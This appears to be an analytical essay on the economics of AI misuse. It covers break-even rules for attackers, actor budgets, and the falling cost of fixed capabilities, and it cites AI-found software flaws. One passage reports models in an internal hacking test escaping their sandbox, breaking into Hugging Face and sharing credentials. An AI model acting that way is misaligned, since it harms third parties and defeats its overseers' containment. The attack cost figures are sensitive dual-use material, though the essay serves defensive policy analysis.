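# How deployment costs delay the misuse of dangerous AI capabilities

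## From a demonstration to real use: stages, actors and costs

AI developers and government institutes test new models for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a dangerous virus. A model can show such an ability in a test long before anyone uses it in a real attack. This delay is called the diffusion lag, and cost is one plausible reason for it. The deployment cost of an attack is everything an attacker must spend to get one real success: model use, failed attempts, checking, skilled labour, materials and expected penalties. Most people who might misuse an AI system won't do so until this cost falls below their cost threshold, which is the lower of what a success is worth to them and what they can afford.

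In software security, eighteen months passed between a public demonstration of AI finding a software flaw and a public report of criminals apparently using AI to develop an attack. In early October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a database engine used in many phones, browsers and other programs. Existing tests had missed the flaw, and an attacker could probably have exploited it. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Google Project Zero (2024), the security team that built the agent with Google DeepMind, published the find on 1 November and believed it was the first public example of its kind. On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a criminal group with a zero-day exploit, meaning attack code for a flaw that has no fix yet. Google's analysts believed the group had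 developed the exploit with AI. The group had planned to use it against many targets at once.

Did attackers hold off for those eighteen months because the method was not yet worth its cost? If so, can anyone predict when such a delay will end and act before then?

### Four stages

A harmful use of AI normally passes through four stages. First, a system performs the harmful task once under test conditions, at whatever expense, demonstrating the capability. Later, it performs the task reliably and cheaply. Then someone who wants to misuse the system gains access to it or to one as good. Finally, an investigator finds it being misused.

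*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of misuse in nearly the same way, into plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility is whether a system can do a harmful task at all. Testers mostly assess this by red-teaming, which means acting as malicious users. Getting the system to do the task is solid evidence that it can, but failing to is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt, an extra tool or another try may reveal an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest leaving a safety margin.

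Performance covers how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task, and how much it adds to the tools an attacker already has. In one experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, and the legislators answered the model's letters only a few per cent less often. That result is better evidence of the danger of faked public opinion than a single convincing letter would be.

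Analysts who study observed use want to know what a capability is used for, who uses it and how often. They have a poor record of guessing these in advance. In the 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviets would break into US networks if encryption code became public. Instead, criminals caused the trouble by using encryption to hide their activities.

Big Sleep's 2024 discovery of a software flaw belongs at the plausibility stage. An ordinary fuzzer, a program that bombards software with malformed input until something breaks, missed the flaw in 150 hours of processor time, so the flaw was not an easy target. But Big Sleep's developers thought a fuzzer tuned to the target would probably have done at least as well, so an attacker with working tools had little reason to switch in 2024. Even strong test scores do not show that a model is ready for real use. The UK government concluded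 that artificial test environments give a limited understanding of real use, and ran weekly hackathons in which teams used frontier models, the most capable of their time, to scan the government's own public code.

Goldstein and Sastry do not treat availability as a separate stage, but it should be one. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic paired the model with Project Glasswing, a programme that works with technology companies and security agencies to prepare the industry for such models. A capability can be reliable and cheap for the people inside such a programme but unavailable to everyone else.

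A dangerous capability can also be demonstrated and cause harm in the same event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. No human attacker had weighed whether the break-in was worth the cost, so a theory about what attackers find worthwhile does not cover accidents of that kind.

### Who might use it, and what they lack

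*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an actor's money, skill, materials and contacts to the rungs of a ladder, with a gate at the height where a particular harm becomes feasible. AI adds rungs, but actors start with different numbers of them, so the same model can lift a well-equipped laboratory through the gate and leave a novice far below it. Complementary inputs are the things an actor needs that the AI cannot supply. For example, the exploit that Google found in May 2026 worked only for someone who already had a valid user's login details.

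*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, grades attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and gives figures for each level. The scale was designed for the theft of AI secrets, but it also applies to other kinds of hacking.

| Actor | Resources for one operation, after Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | What the actor tends to lack |
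|---|---|---|
| Individuals | One person for days or weeks, $1,000 to $10,000 | Skill, money, time |
| Small groups | About $10,000 for casual work, up to $1 million for the best funded | Range of skills, infrastructure, materials |
| Organised criminals | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million | Motive, where an attack does not pay |
| States | 100 people for a year and $10 million; for top priorities, 1,000 people for years and $1 billion | Motive, where other means already work |

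The actors' budgets span a factor of a million. A deployment cost of $50,000 shuts out a lone amateur, may deter a criminal gang, and is negligible for a state. Even that figure overstates the obstacle for states because, as an earlier RAND study (2024) pointed out, a state that has already paid for its staff and infrastructure can mount one more attack for far less than the full cost of developing it. Cost thresholds therefore hold back individuals and small groups the most and governments the least.

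Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has forecast which of these actors AI would help. In January 2024, its *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that novices would gain most, though from a low base, in phishing and similar deception. It predicted minimal gains for organised criminals in writing malware and exploits. In May 2025, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* still held that only highly capable states could make full use of AI in advanced operations in the near term. A year later Google caught criminals with an AI-built zero-day, which casts doubt on the ranking of states above criminals.

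The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) rates AI as unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If that is right, cheaper AI mainly helps people who already wanted to attack, including those who could not afford to before.

### What a model costs to run

Companies that sell access to a language model charge by the token, a piece of text that averages slightly less than an English word. They charge more per million output tokens than per million input tokens. A single question costs very little. An agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools, costs far more because the model processes most of the task's history again at each step, though discounts on repeated text reduce this cost.

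Failed attempts add to the cost of each success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt uses 2 million input tokens at $3 per million and 100,000 output tokens at $15 per million. It costs $6 plus $1.50, or $7.50. If one attempt in forty works, a success costs $300 on average. Halving the token price or doubling the success rate would cut that to $150. Repetition on this scale already happens. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sending a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check attack code.

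Someone also has to identify the successful attempt. When Big Sleep was right, the program crashed, so the agent could confirm the result immediately. Hacking suits brute repetition partly because a machine can do much of this checking with little computing. A novice following a laboratory protocol, by contrast, may need weeks of bench work to learn that the protocol was wrong. Checking matters for propaganda too. In a cost model cited by Goldstein and Sastry, the savings from using AI depend on the share of usable text and the chance of discovery.

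Prices also depend on who holds the model. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers send it text and get text back. The developer can refuse requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. An open-weight model is a set of trained parameters that anyone can download. Its user either pays for hardware and electricity or rents computing power, and the developer cannot control how the model is used. Investigators also have no developer logs to consult, so they must rely on criminal forums, leaked chats and journalism.

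Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wrote in 2025 that developers usually keep the best models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. This gap is the availability lag. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she adds that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Criminals do not always wait for an open model. Google's analysts found groups that abuse free trials and cycle through accounts to use closed models, so criminals may not pay the list price.

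### Starting and stopping the clock

Attackers took either eighteen months or nearly ten years to catch up, and both figures are defensible because they count from different starting points. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which machines found and patched software flaws with no human help, and CSIS draws on that contest for its ladder of cyber capabilities. If the capability is defined as "a machine finds a flaw by itself", the count starts there and gives nearly ten years. But the contest software was written for the occasion and the machines were not language models, which is a good reason to start with Big Sleep in 2024 instead and count eighteen months.

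The end of the delay is just as hard to date. Google's analysts wrote that they had identified criminals "using" the exploit, but also that its discovery may have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered with its use. If only a successful attack counts, the delay did not end in May 2026.

The date also depends on the actor. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. That would make the lag twenty-two months for more routine attackers, but those attacks used only known weaknesses, and exploiting a published flaw is easier than finding an unknown one. The lag would be longer still for attacks on critical infrastructure. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that Britain would face AI-powered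 attacks of this kind within two years.

Secrecy makes it hard to tell when states start using a capability. Most advanced hacking campaigns go on for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND, and many never become public. The first observed use therefore shows only that use had begun by then. A government may have been finding software flaws with AI within weeks of Big Sleep, or before it, and the public record would look the same.

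A figure for the lag between demonstration and use means little unless we know which capability, demonstration and class of actor it refers to, and what event counts as use. The availability lag is easier to measure because a download has a release date.

### The argument from cost

People who hope that deployment costs will buy time assume that misuse won't begin until costs fall, that costs will fall gradually enough for someone to anticipate the drop, and that defenders can use the delay to prepare.

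The delay between Big Sleep and criminal use is most naturally explained by cost, but other explanations fit the same dates. Attackers may have lacked access or interest, or they may have acted without being detected. The models of 2026 were also better than the one behind Big Sleep, so the criminals may have been waiting for more capable models rather than a lower price. One detail partly supports the cost explanation. The flaw in the criminal case was a logic error, which fuzzers tend to miss and language models are good at spotting, whereas Big Sleep's was a memory error, which fuzzers are good at finding. Criminal use appeared where AI had an advantage over the older, cheaper tool.

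Toner distinguishes the frontier, the best ability available at a given time, from a fixed level of capability. Reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, while matching a fixed capability rapidly gets cheaper. If that decline is smooth, an observer can project when the cost will cross a given actor's threshold. But Toner allows that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better hackers, and such a sudden drop in cost would be hard to project. Forecasting has already proved difficult. In May 2025 the NCSC called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027, and fourteen months later OpenAI's escaped models had carried out most of one.

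Defenders have clearly succeeded at least once in using this time, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. In July 2025 Google announced that its analysts, with Big Sleep's help, had found an SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use, and had stopped them from using it. That was less than nine months after Big Sleep's first published find. But SQLite's developers are unusually quick, as their same-day fix in 2024 showed. The NCSC expects a large proportion of systems to fall behind the AI-enabled threat, and the owners of those systems need far longer than a day to fix flaws.

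## When an attack is worth its cost

The delay between the demonstration of a dangerous capability and its misuse depends partly on how cheap an attack must become before a given attacker will run it. An attacker who reasons like a business multiplies the value of a success by its probability, then subtracts all costs, including expected penalties. The attack is worth running if the result exceeds the expected gain from the best alternative use of the same time and money, and if the attack fits the attacker's budget.

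### The break-even rule

For a single attempt, the rule is:

*p* × *V* − *m* − *c* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds and *V* is what a success is worth to the attacker. The AI model costs *m* per attempt, and *c* covers the other costs, including labour and expected penalties. The last term, *g*, is the net gain from the best alternative.

In an invented example, a target is worth $2,000 and an attack works 2% of the time, so an attempt is worth $40 on average. If the other costs come to $10 and the attacker has no more profitable alternative, the attack is worth trying only if the model costs at most $30 per attempt. At that price, fifty attempts cost $2,000 including the other costs and yield one success on average, so the deployment cost equals the value of the target. Some of the $10 may be an expected penalty. For example, a 1-in-20,000 chance per attempt of losing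 $100,000 would account for $5 of it.

If the target is worth $500,000 and everything else stays the same, an attempt is worth $10,000, so the attacker can spend up to $9,990 on the model. The model's price would have to halve more than eight times to fall from $9,990 to $30. Rich targets usually have better defences, but even if the chance of success fell from 2% to 0.1%, the attacker could still spend $490 on the model per attempt. As models get cheaper, attackers who want money are therefore likely to reach high-value targets first, and attacks that use model time on each of many ordinary victims are likely to come last.

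*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) uses a simpler version of the rule that leaves out other uses of the attacker's money. In that version, an attack stops paying once the chance of blocking it reaches one minus the ratio of its cost to its benefit. If an attempt costs $40 in all, the owner of the $2,000 target has to block 98% of attempts, and the owner of the $500,000 target has to block 99.992%.

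In theory, attackers below break-even would not attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which a defender invests first and an attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker's best choice is not to search at all until the value of the flaw, times the productivity of the search, divided by the cost of the search, exceeds a threshold set by the defender's speed. Doubling the search's productivity raises this ratio as much as halving its cost, so a better model can make searching worthwhile even if prices stay the same.

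Start-up costs make it harder for an attack to pay off. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an attacker pays a fixed sum to adopt AI and a running cost that grows with use. Suppose the model in the first example costs $25 per attempt, which leaves a profit of $5. If attackers must first spend $5,000 on software and setup, they need a thousand attempts to earn it back, which is worthwhile for a gang that attacks every day but not for an occasional thief.

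### Profit and budget

The rule gives two limits on deployment cost. The profit threshold is the highest cost at which a successful attack is still better for the actor than the alternative. The budget threshold is the highest cost the actor can pay. An actor's cost threshold is the lower of the two, and which one is lower varies between actors.

Suppose an attempt on the $500,000 target costs a total of $1,000. Each attempt is worth $10,000 on average, so the attack is very profitable on average, with an expected cost of $50,000 per success. But someone with $10,000, the most a lone individual has for one operation on the RAND scale, can pay for only ten attempts, which give an 18% chance of at least one success. Even fifty attempts all fail about 36% of the time. To be 95% sure of succeeding at least once, the attacker needs 149 attempts, which cost $149,000. A well-funded criminal group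 can keep trying until it succeeds, but a lone attacker will probably run out of money first. If the attack also needed $50,000 of preparation, the lone attacker couldn't afford even one attempt.

These calculations treat the attempts as independent. The blogger lucavauda points out in *Failure got cheap* that this was false of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. They left one another messages with credentials and techniques, so later attempts started from what earlier ones had learned. Each attempt's chance of success can therefore rise as an attacker spends more. It can also stay at zero, however much the attacker spends, if the model can't do one necessary step.

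### The cost of a suspicion and the cost of a result

Published cost figures for AI hacking are often for something short of a successful attack. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) uses "bugonomics" to mean the economics of finding, proving and fixing software flaws. It distinguishes between a candidate, which is a suspected flaw, a validated finding, which is a flaw someone has confirmed, and an impact-backed finding, which is a confirmed flaw that someone has also shown an attacker could use.

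Generating candidates costs the number of runs times the token bill for each run, plus the cost of tools such as test machines. Validating them costs the number of candidates times the hours each one takes to check times the checker's hourly wage. Pesoli and his co-authors calculate the cost of a validated finding by adding these two costs and dividing by the number of candidates that turn out to be real. An impact-backed finding costs more because the total also includes the cost of proving the impact and is divided by the smaller number of flaws that an attacker could exploit.

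In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a campaign of a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that phrase means 24 to 48, the average cost per reported finding was at most $417 to $833. The run that found the best-known flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, cost under $50. But the cost of finding that flaw should include the other runs, because nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed.

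Their second example is the Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not publish what the scan cost, so Pesoli and colleagues used a plausible range of $5,000 to $20,000. They also assumed that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour would need between half an hour and two hours per report.

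| Firefox, on the assumptions of Pesoli and colleagues | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tools | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Checking 112 reports | $5,600 | $56,000 |
| Model cost per report | $45 | $179 |
| Model and checking cost per accepted flaw | $482 | $3,455 |

On these assumptions, an accepted flaw costs ten to twenty times as much as a report. Halving the model bill lowers the cost of an accepted flaw by only 24% in the low case and 13% in the high case. Switching to a cheaper but less accurate model could even raise that cost, because someone has to check the extra false alarms.

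Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, found much the same for defenders. They simulated the use of language models in security operations centres, the teams that sort through a company's security alerts, and most of the arrangements they tried lost money. The result depended mainly on whether the model was accurate enough to work without supervision, and less on the model's price.

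Attackers can tolerate errors more easily than defenders can. A defender who ignores a real alert may lose the company's data, whereas an attacker can discard a failed attempt if it didn't raise an alarm. Attackers also don't have to write a patch or convince a maintainer. But they have to reach the target, avoid detection and turn access into something they want, and the Firefox figures don't include the cost of those steps. In a separate experiment, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two crude exploits against a test version of the browser with security features removed. Firefox's other layers of defence would have stopped both. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense was offering up to $3 million for a working attack on Google's Chrome browser. That price also reflects scarcity and secrecy, so it doesn't measure the cost of developing an attack, but buyers clearly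 want much more than a crude exploit provides.

### Why most people escape

Economists of cybercrime used the break-even rule long before language models. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though most take poor care of their security. They argue that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would yield.

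*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, distinguishes scalable attacks from those that take separate effort for each victim. Doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost of a scalable attack, such as spam, but the cost of the other kind rises in proportion to the number of victims. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that singling people out pays only when they have far more than the average to steal, so everyone else gets scalable attacks. Few people are that wealthy, since by Herley's figure under 2% of Americans have above-average wealth.

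The attacker also has to find the right victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the attacker breaks even when one attack in twenty succeeds. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Doctors reading mammograms manage a ratio of about fifteen, even with decades of practice and millions of cases. In one of Herley's examples, where one person in 100,000 is worth attacking and one attack in ten has to succeed, the attacker can profitably go after fewer than 1% of the people worth attacking.

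Thieves also have to collect the money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on money mules, who accept a transfer and send the money on in a form the bank can't reverse. A mule is good for one or two transfers. Mules were harder to recruit than passwords were to steal, which would explain why stolen bank credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million. Some of this is out of date because cryptocurrency, not AI, has made illegal payments much easier to collect, but the reasoning fits a later case well. In *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) looked at industrial control devices connected to the internet. Researchers had warned of attacks on these devices for nearly a decade, and the number of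 vulnerable devices had kept growing, but the predicted attacks had not come.

### Small victims and tailored attacks

Herley's account depends on the expense of giving each victim individual attention. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models would remove that expense. Attackers used to choose between putting a lot of work into one rich target and using the same crude attack on millions of people. A model that can read each victim's files could let them tailor attacks to millions of people. In the paper's toy formula, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. If that cost falls far enough, software with a few hundred users becomes worth attacking. Such software tends to contain easy flaws, because neither criminals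 nor honest researchers have had a reason to look for them.

To test this, the researchers gave a model the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The run cost $270. The model reported 54 extensions as vulnerable. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were, three of them seriously. Each serious flaw therefore cost $90 to find, or more than nine cents per user even if the attacker could reach everyone who had the extension. The researchers still judged the attack uneconomic. They noted that companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for a flaw of this type.

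Their $270 also leaves out their own work. At the hourly rates and checking times that Pesoli and colleagues assumed, checking 54 reports would cost between $2,700 and $27,000, bringing the total cost per serious flaw to between $990 and $9,090. If software could do the checking, that would drop back to about $90 per flaw. Carlini and colleagues expected that to happen. For tiny programs like these, automated checking would bring the attack closer to being profitable than any likely cut in token prices would.

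A second test used half a million emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool searched them for $1.50 and found about 300 passwords. Cheap language models found more than 600, with fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100. A stronger model read all of each employee's mail together, for 150 employees, and found that one of them was having an affair, a secret a blackmailer could use. Processing everything with that model would cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per person, far less than a human investigator would charge. But if the affair was the only secret worth money, the blackmailer would have spent several thousand dollars to find it and would still have to get the victim to pay.

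Collecting the money has changed less. In another test, a model ordered a $500 transfer on a bank's website for about $3 in tokens. The bank requires a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient, so a real thief would have needed more than the model to complete the transfer.

In some of these cases, the two sides of the formula were already close enough in 2025 that a fall in prices could close the gap, and Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to follow as soon as attacks became profitable. They expected the models of the time to help competent criminal groups short of staff and money, but to do little for state hackers, who already had all the resources they needed. That judgement applied to 2025 models, which were worse than human experts at finding flaws, and it holds less well for the stronger models released since.

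### More actors as costs fall

So far the argument has followed one attacker choosing among targets. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, considers the number of attackers. In its model, actors compare the value of an AI capability to them with the cost of acquiring it. As Toner also argued, that cost tends to fall once someone has demonstrated the capability, and each drop brings in actors for whom the capability wasn't worth the earlier cost. This widens the gap between the number of actors who want the capability and the number a government is willing to let have it, even if the rules stay the same.

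Measures that raise the cost of an attack, such as export controls, deter attackers whose profit is small. In the earlier example, a surcharge of $5 per attempt stops an attacker who was making $3 per attempt but not one who was making $9,000.

As deployment costs fall, the number of targets worth attacking grows at a rate that depends on how value is distributed among them, and wealth and fame are distributed very unevenly. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of targets worth more than a given sum doubles whenever that sum halves. If a thousand targets are worth attacking today, halving the deployment cost once makes it two thousand, and halving it ten times makes it about a million. Even if the cost fell steadily, people defending ordinary users would then see few attacks for a long time, followed by a rapid increase.

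*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates this growth by multiplying the number of actors by the number of attacks each one attempts, with and without AI. The total generally rises, both because existing attackers do more and because new ones join. But in the scenario of espionage by the most capable attackers, the estimated number of attacks falls with the AI available at the time. Lower costs don't necessarily lead well-funded attackers to attack more.

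### Hard cases for the rule

A state that spies or sabotages for political reasons isn't seeking a profit, so *V* is not a sum of money. The state still has a budget, and its intelligence service already employs hackers and can buy exploits. Its choice depends on whether AI does the job better or more quietly than they do, so *g* is usually the deciding term. An observer can explain anything a state does by supposing that it valued the result enough, but that reasoning is circular. What a government has paid for similar things in the past is better evidence of *V* than the attack that needs explaining.

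An ideological group with little money is limited almost entirely by its budget. It may value success so highly that no realistic cost would deter it. Defences that only make an attack less profitable, such as blocking ransom payments, will not deter it either. It also has less to pay for because, as Herley observed, an attacker who wants attention or damage has finished once he is in. The hackers who erased the journalist Mat Honan's digital life spent several hours getting into a Twitter and an iTunes account, and Herley doubted that they could have made any money from it. Such a group can reach its threshold for attacking a target before a criminal gang does, so the richest targets are not always attacked first.

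Stolen computing accounts still cost attackers something, because they could have sold the accounts instead and because providers shut such accounts down. If stolen access costs a tenth of the list price, the attacker in the first example, who could afford $30 per attempt, can run a model whose list price is $300. The attack is then already worthwhile, but a forecast based on published prices would have it start only after a further tenfold fall in price. Theft doesn't reduce the other $10 per attempt, so it saves most on attacks that use a lot of computing and little labour.

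Attackers may most often pass up a profitable AI attack because an older method is cheaper. If the attacker in the first example could earn $25 by sending ordinary fraudulent emails for the same effort, the model can cost at most $5 before the emails become the better choice. Attackers have many such alternatives. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, in which criminals got in by exploiting a software flaw in 20% of cases, by abusing credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. Investigators at the security firm Mandiant, who see a different set of incidents, put exploits at 33%. Someone who can buy a working password has little use for an undiscovered flaw, however cheap it is to find. Low use of AI exploits is therefore weak evidence that they are expensive. Pesoli and colleagues add that public incident data miss much of the high-end activity, so the data may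 not be good evidence of low use either.

Defending against cheaper attacks can make a more expensive attack worth its cost. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models attackers who must cover the fixed cost of developing an attack and the expected cost of being identified. When defenders make existing routes less rewarding, some attackers drop out, but the highly capable ones who remain have more to gain from inventing a new route. A company that stops password theft may therefore push its most capable attackers towards AI-built exploits, even if the cost of the AI doesn't change.

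### Is it really cost that stops attackers?

A sceptic can point out that almost anyone could pay for a run of the OpenBSD campaign, which cost about $20 on average, yet most people are not hackers because they lack the skill, time, contacts or desire. On this view, the price of a model explains very little about who carries out attacks, and lower prices will not change much.

Skill and time are costs too. Someone who can't write an exploit can hire a person who can, rent the tools or spend a year learning, and each of these belongs in *c*. If AI does the specialist's work, it lowers the deployment cost even when the tokens are expensive, because the specialist costs more. Herley thought cost was the "principal brake on attacker effort". If attacks were free, he argued, criminals would attack every target all the time, and there would be far more spam than there is.

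The reply works where money can buy what is missing. Criminals can buy a good deal, including ready-made ransomware tools. When Herley wrote, access to a thousand hijacked computers in a rich country reportedly sold for $100 to $180. The reply works less well for things that no market sells reliably, such as the trust of accomplices or some laboratory skills. Carlini and colleagues treated time and money as exchangeable and called this a simplification. When money can't buy an input, naming it is clearer than inventing a price for it, because a cheaper model won't supply it.

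It makes more sense to apply the rule only to people who already want to attack. Counting conscience as a very large cost would extend it to everyone else, but the rule would then fit every possible fact. Applied only to people who want to attack, it makes predictions that could turn out false. These people should choose targets in rough order of value relative to cost, and they should switch methods when relative prices change. If the tools got much cheaper and they did neither, the sceptic would be right.

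## How fast a fixed AI capability gets cheaper

Predicting when an attacker will reach a cost threshold requires an estimate of how fast the deployment cost is falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the two trends that Toner described. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running whichever model held the record rose three- to eighteenfold a year.

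The cost of matching an old score can fall while the cost of setting a new record rises, because each new record takes far more computation than the last. If the price per token falls tenfold, matching the old score costs a tenth as much as before. But if a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times what the old one did.

### Why rich developers get there first

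Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same split for training, the computation that produces a model. As chips and algorithms improve, a given level of performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). The same budget also buys better performance, so every developer improves, including the richest (the performance effect).

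In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give an example in which a large investor, a smaller company and an individual each keep their training spending constant. The large investor reaches a new Capability X first. By the time the company reaches it, the investor has moved on to something better, and the individual gets there last. A dangerous capability will therefore usually appear first among a few large firms, which governments can identify and question. Heim and Pilz call the time before many poorer groups can reproduce it a "critical period" and expect it to be short.

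There are exceptions. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A small laboratory might therefore produce a specialised model with a dangerous use. And where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up.

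The example also assumes that people can use only models they trained themselves. Attackers rarely need to train a model, because they can rent or download one. The access effect is therefore a better guide to when a rival developer can match the leader than to when a criminal can.

### Training, running and copying

Training cost is what a developer pays once to produce a model. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5, so the cost fell by a factor of almost four each year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

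Running cost is what each use of the finished model costs. It usually matters more to an attacker than training cost, which someone else has paid. Copying cost is the cost of obtaining an existing ability without repeating the original work. For an open-weight model, that is the cost of a download. A closed model is harder to copy, but a developer can train a smaller model to imitate its answers (distillation).

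Better chips and better algorithms lower both training and running costs. Distillation lowers running costs because a smaller model does less computing per token. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much each cause contributed to the fall in running costs. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the price of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year among the most cost-effective models overall, and 4.6-fold among open-weight ones. Any company can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of computing. The gap between the two figures, a factor of about 1.15, probably reflects shrinking profit margins on closed models. Of the 4.6-fold fall, cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.43, and better algorithms, including distillation, account for the remaining factor of 3.2.

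On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, algorithms contributed almost the same factor, 3.3, but margins contributed about 2.5. Sellers can't cut their margins forever, so that part of the price fall should slow. But chips may now be contributing more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore did about 1.8 times as much work for agents as a year earlier.

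A better harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, can improve results without any change to the model. In December 2025, the best commercial model on ARC Prize's list solved 37.6% of the unfamiliar visual puzzles in its ARC-AGI-2 test, at $2.20 per puzzle. A harness that the company Poetiq had built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 54% at $30 per puzzle. Poetiq's harness later took OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, compared with 60% for the average human. Poetiq had not trained the model for the test, though one observer objected that the method might work only on puzzles of this kind. If such a method works on real tasks, a model already on sale can become more capable without its developer doing anything.

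### Measured price falls

The simplest way to measure the fall in cost is to choose a test score and record the lowest cost of reaching it at each date. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, calls this "expenditure at fixed score". For tasks where each attempt either succeeds or fails, the equivalent is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. This is the model's part of the deployment cost. Neither figure can be calculated until some model can reach the score or complete the task.

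In early 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price per token fell for models that matched earlier scores on six benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA-Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million. Depending on the benchmark, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but the fastest falls were so recent that Epoch AI doubted they would last.

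Falling prices per token overstate how fast a capability gets cheaper if newer models use more tokens, as models that reason at length before answering do. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the tokens each model used on a whole test by the lowest available price, then fitted a trend to the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) relies on a single comparison. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The later model cost more per token, so the total cost fell less than the token count, by about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

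Two other estimates differ widely. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* bases its estimate on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual programming tasks, and Aider Polyglot, another programming test. Matching GPT-4's WeirdML score cost about 60 cents per task with GPT-4 and 0.14 cents with a later open-weight model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked list prices without holding quality fixed and found that economy models took 1.1 years to halve in price. Economy models also improved over that time, so the price of a fixed level of quality would have fallen faster.

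| What was priced | Period | Fall per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at fixed scores on six tests | To early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | Epoch AI |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | Gundlach and colleagues |
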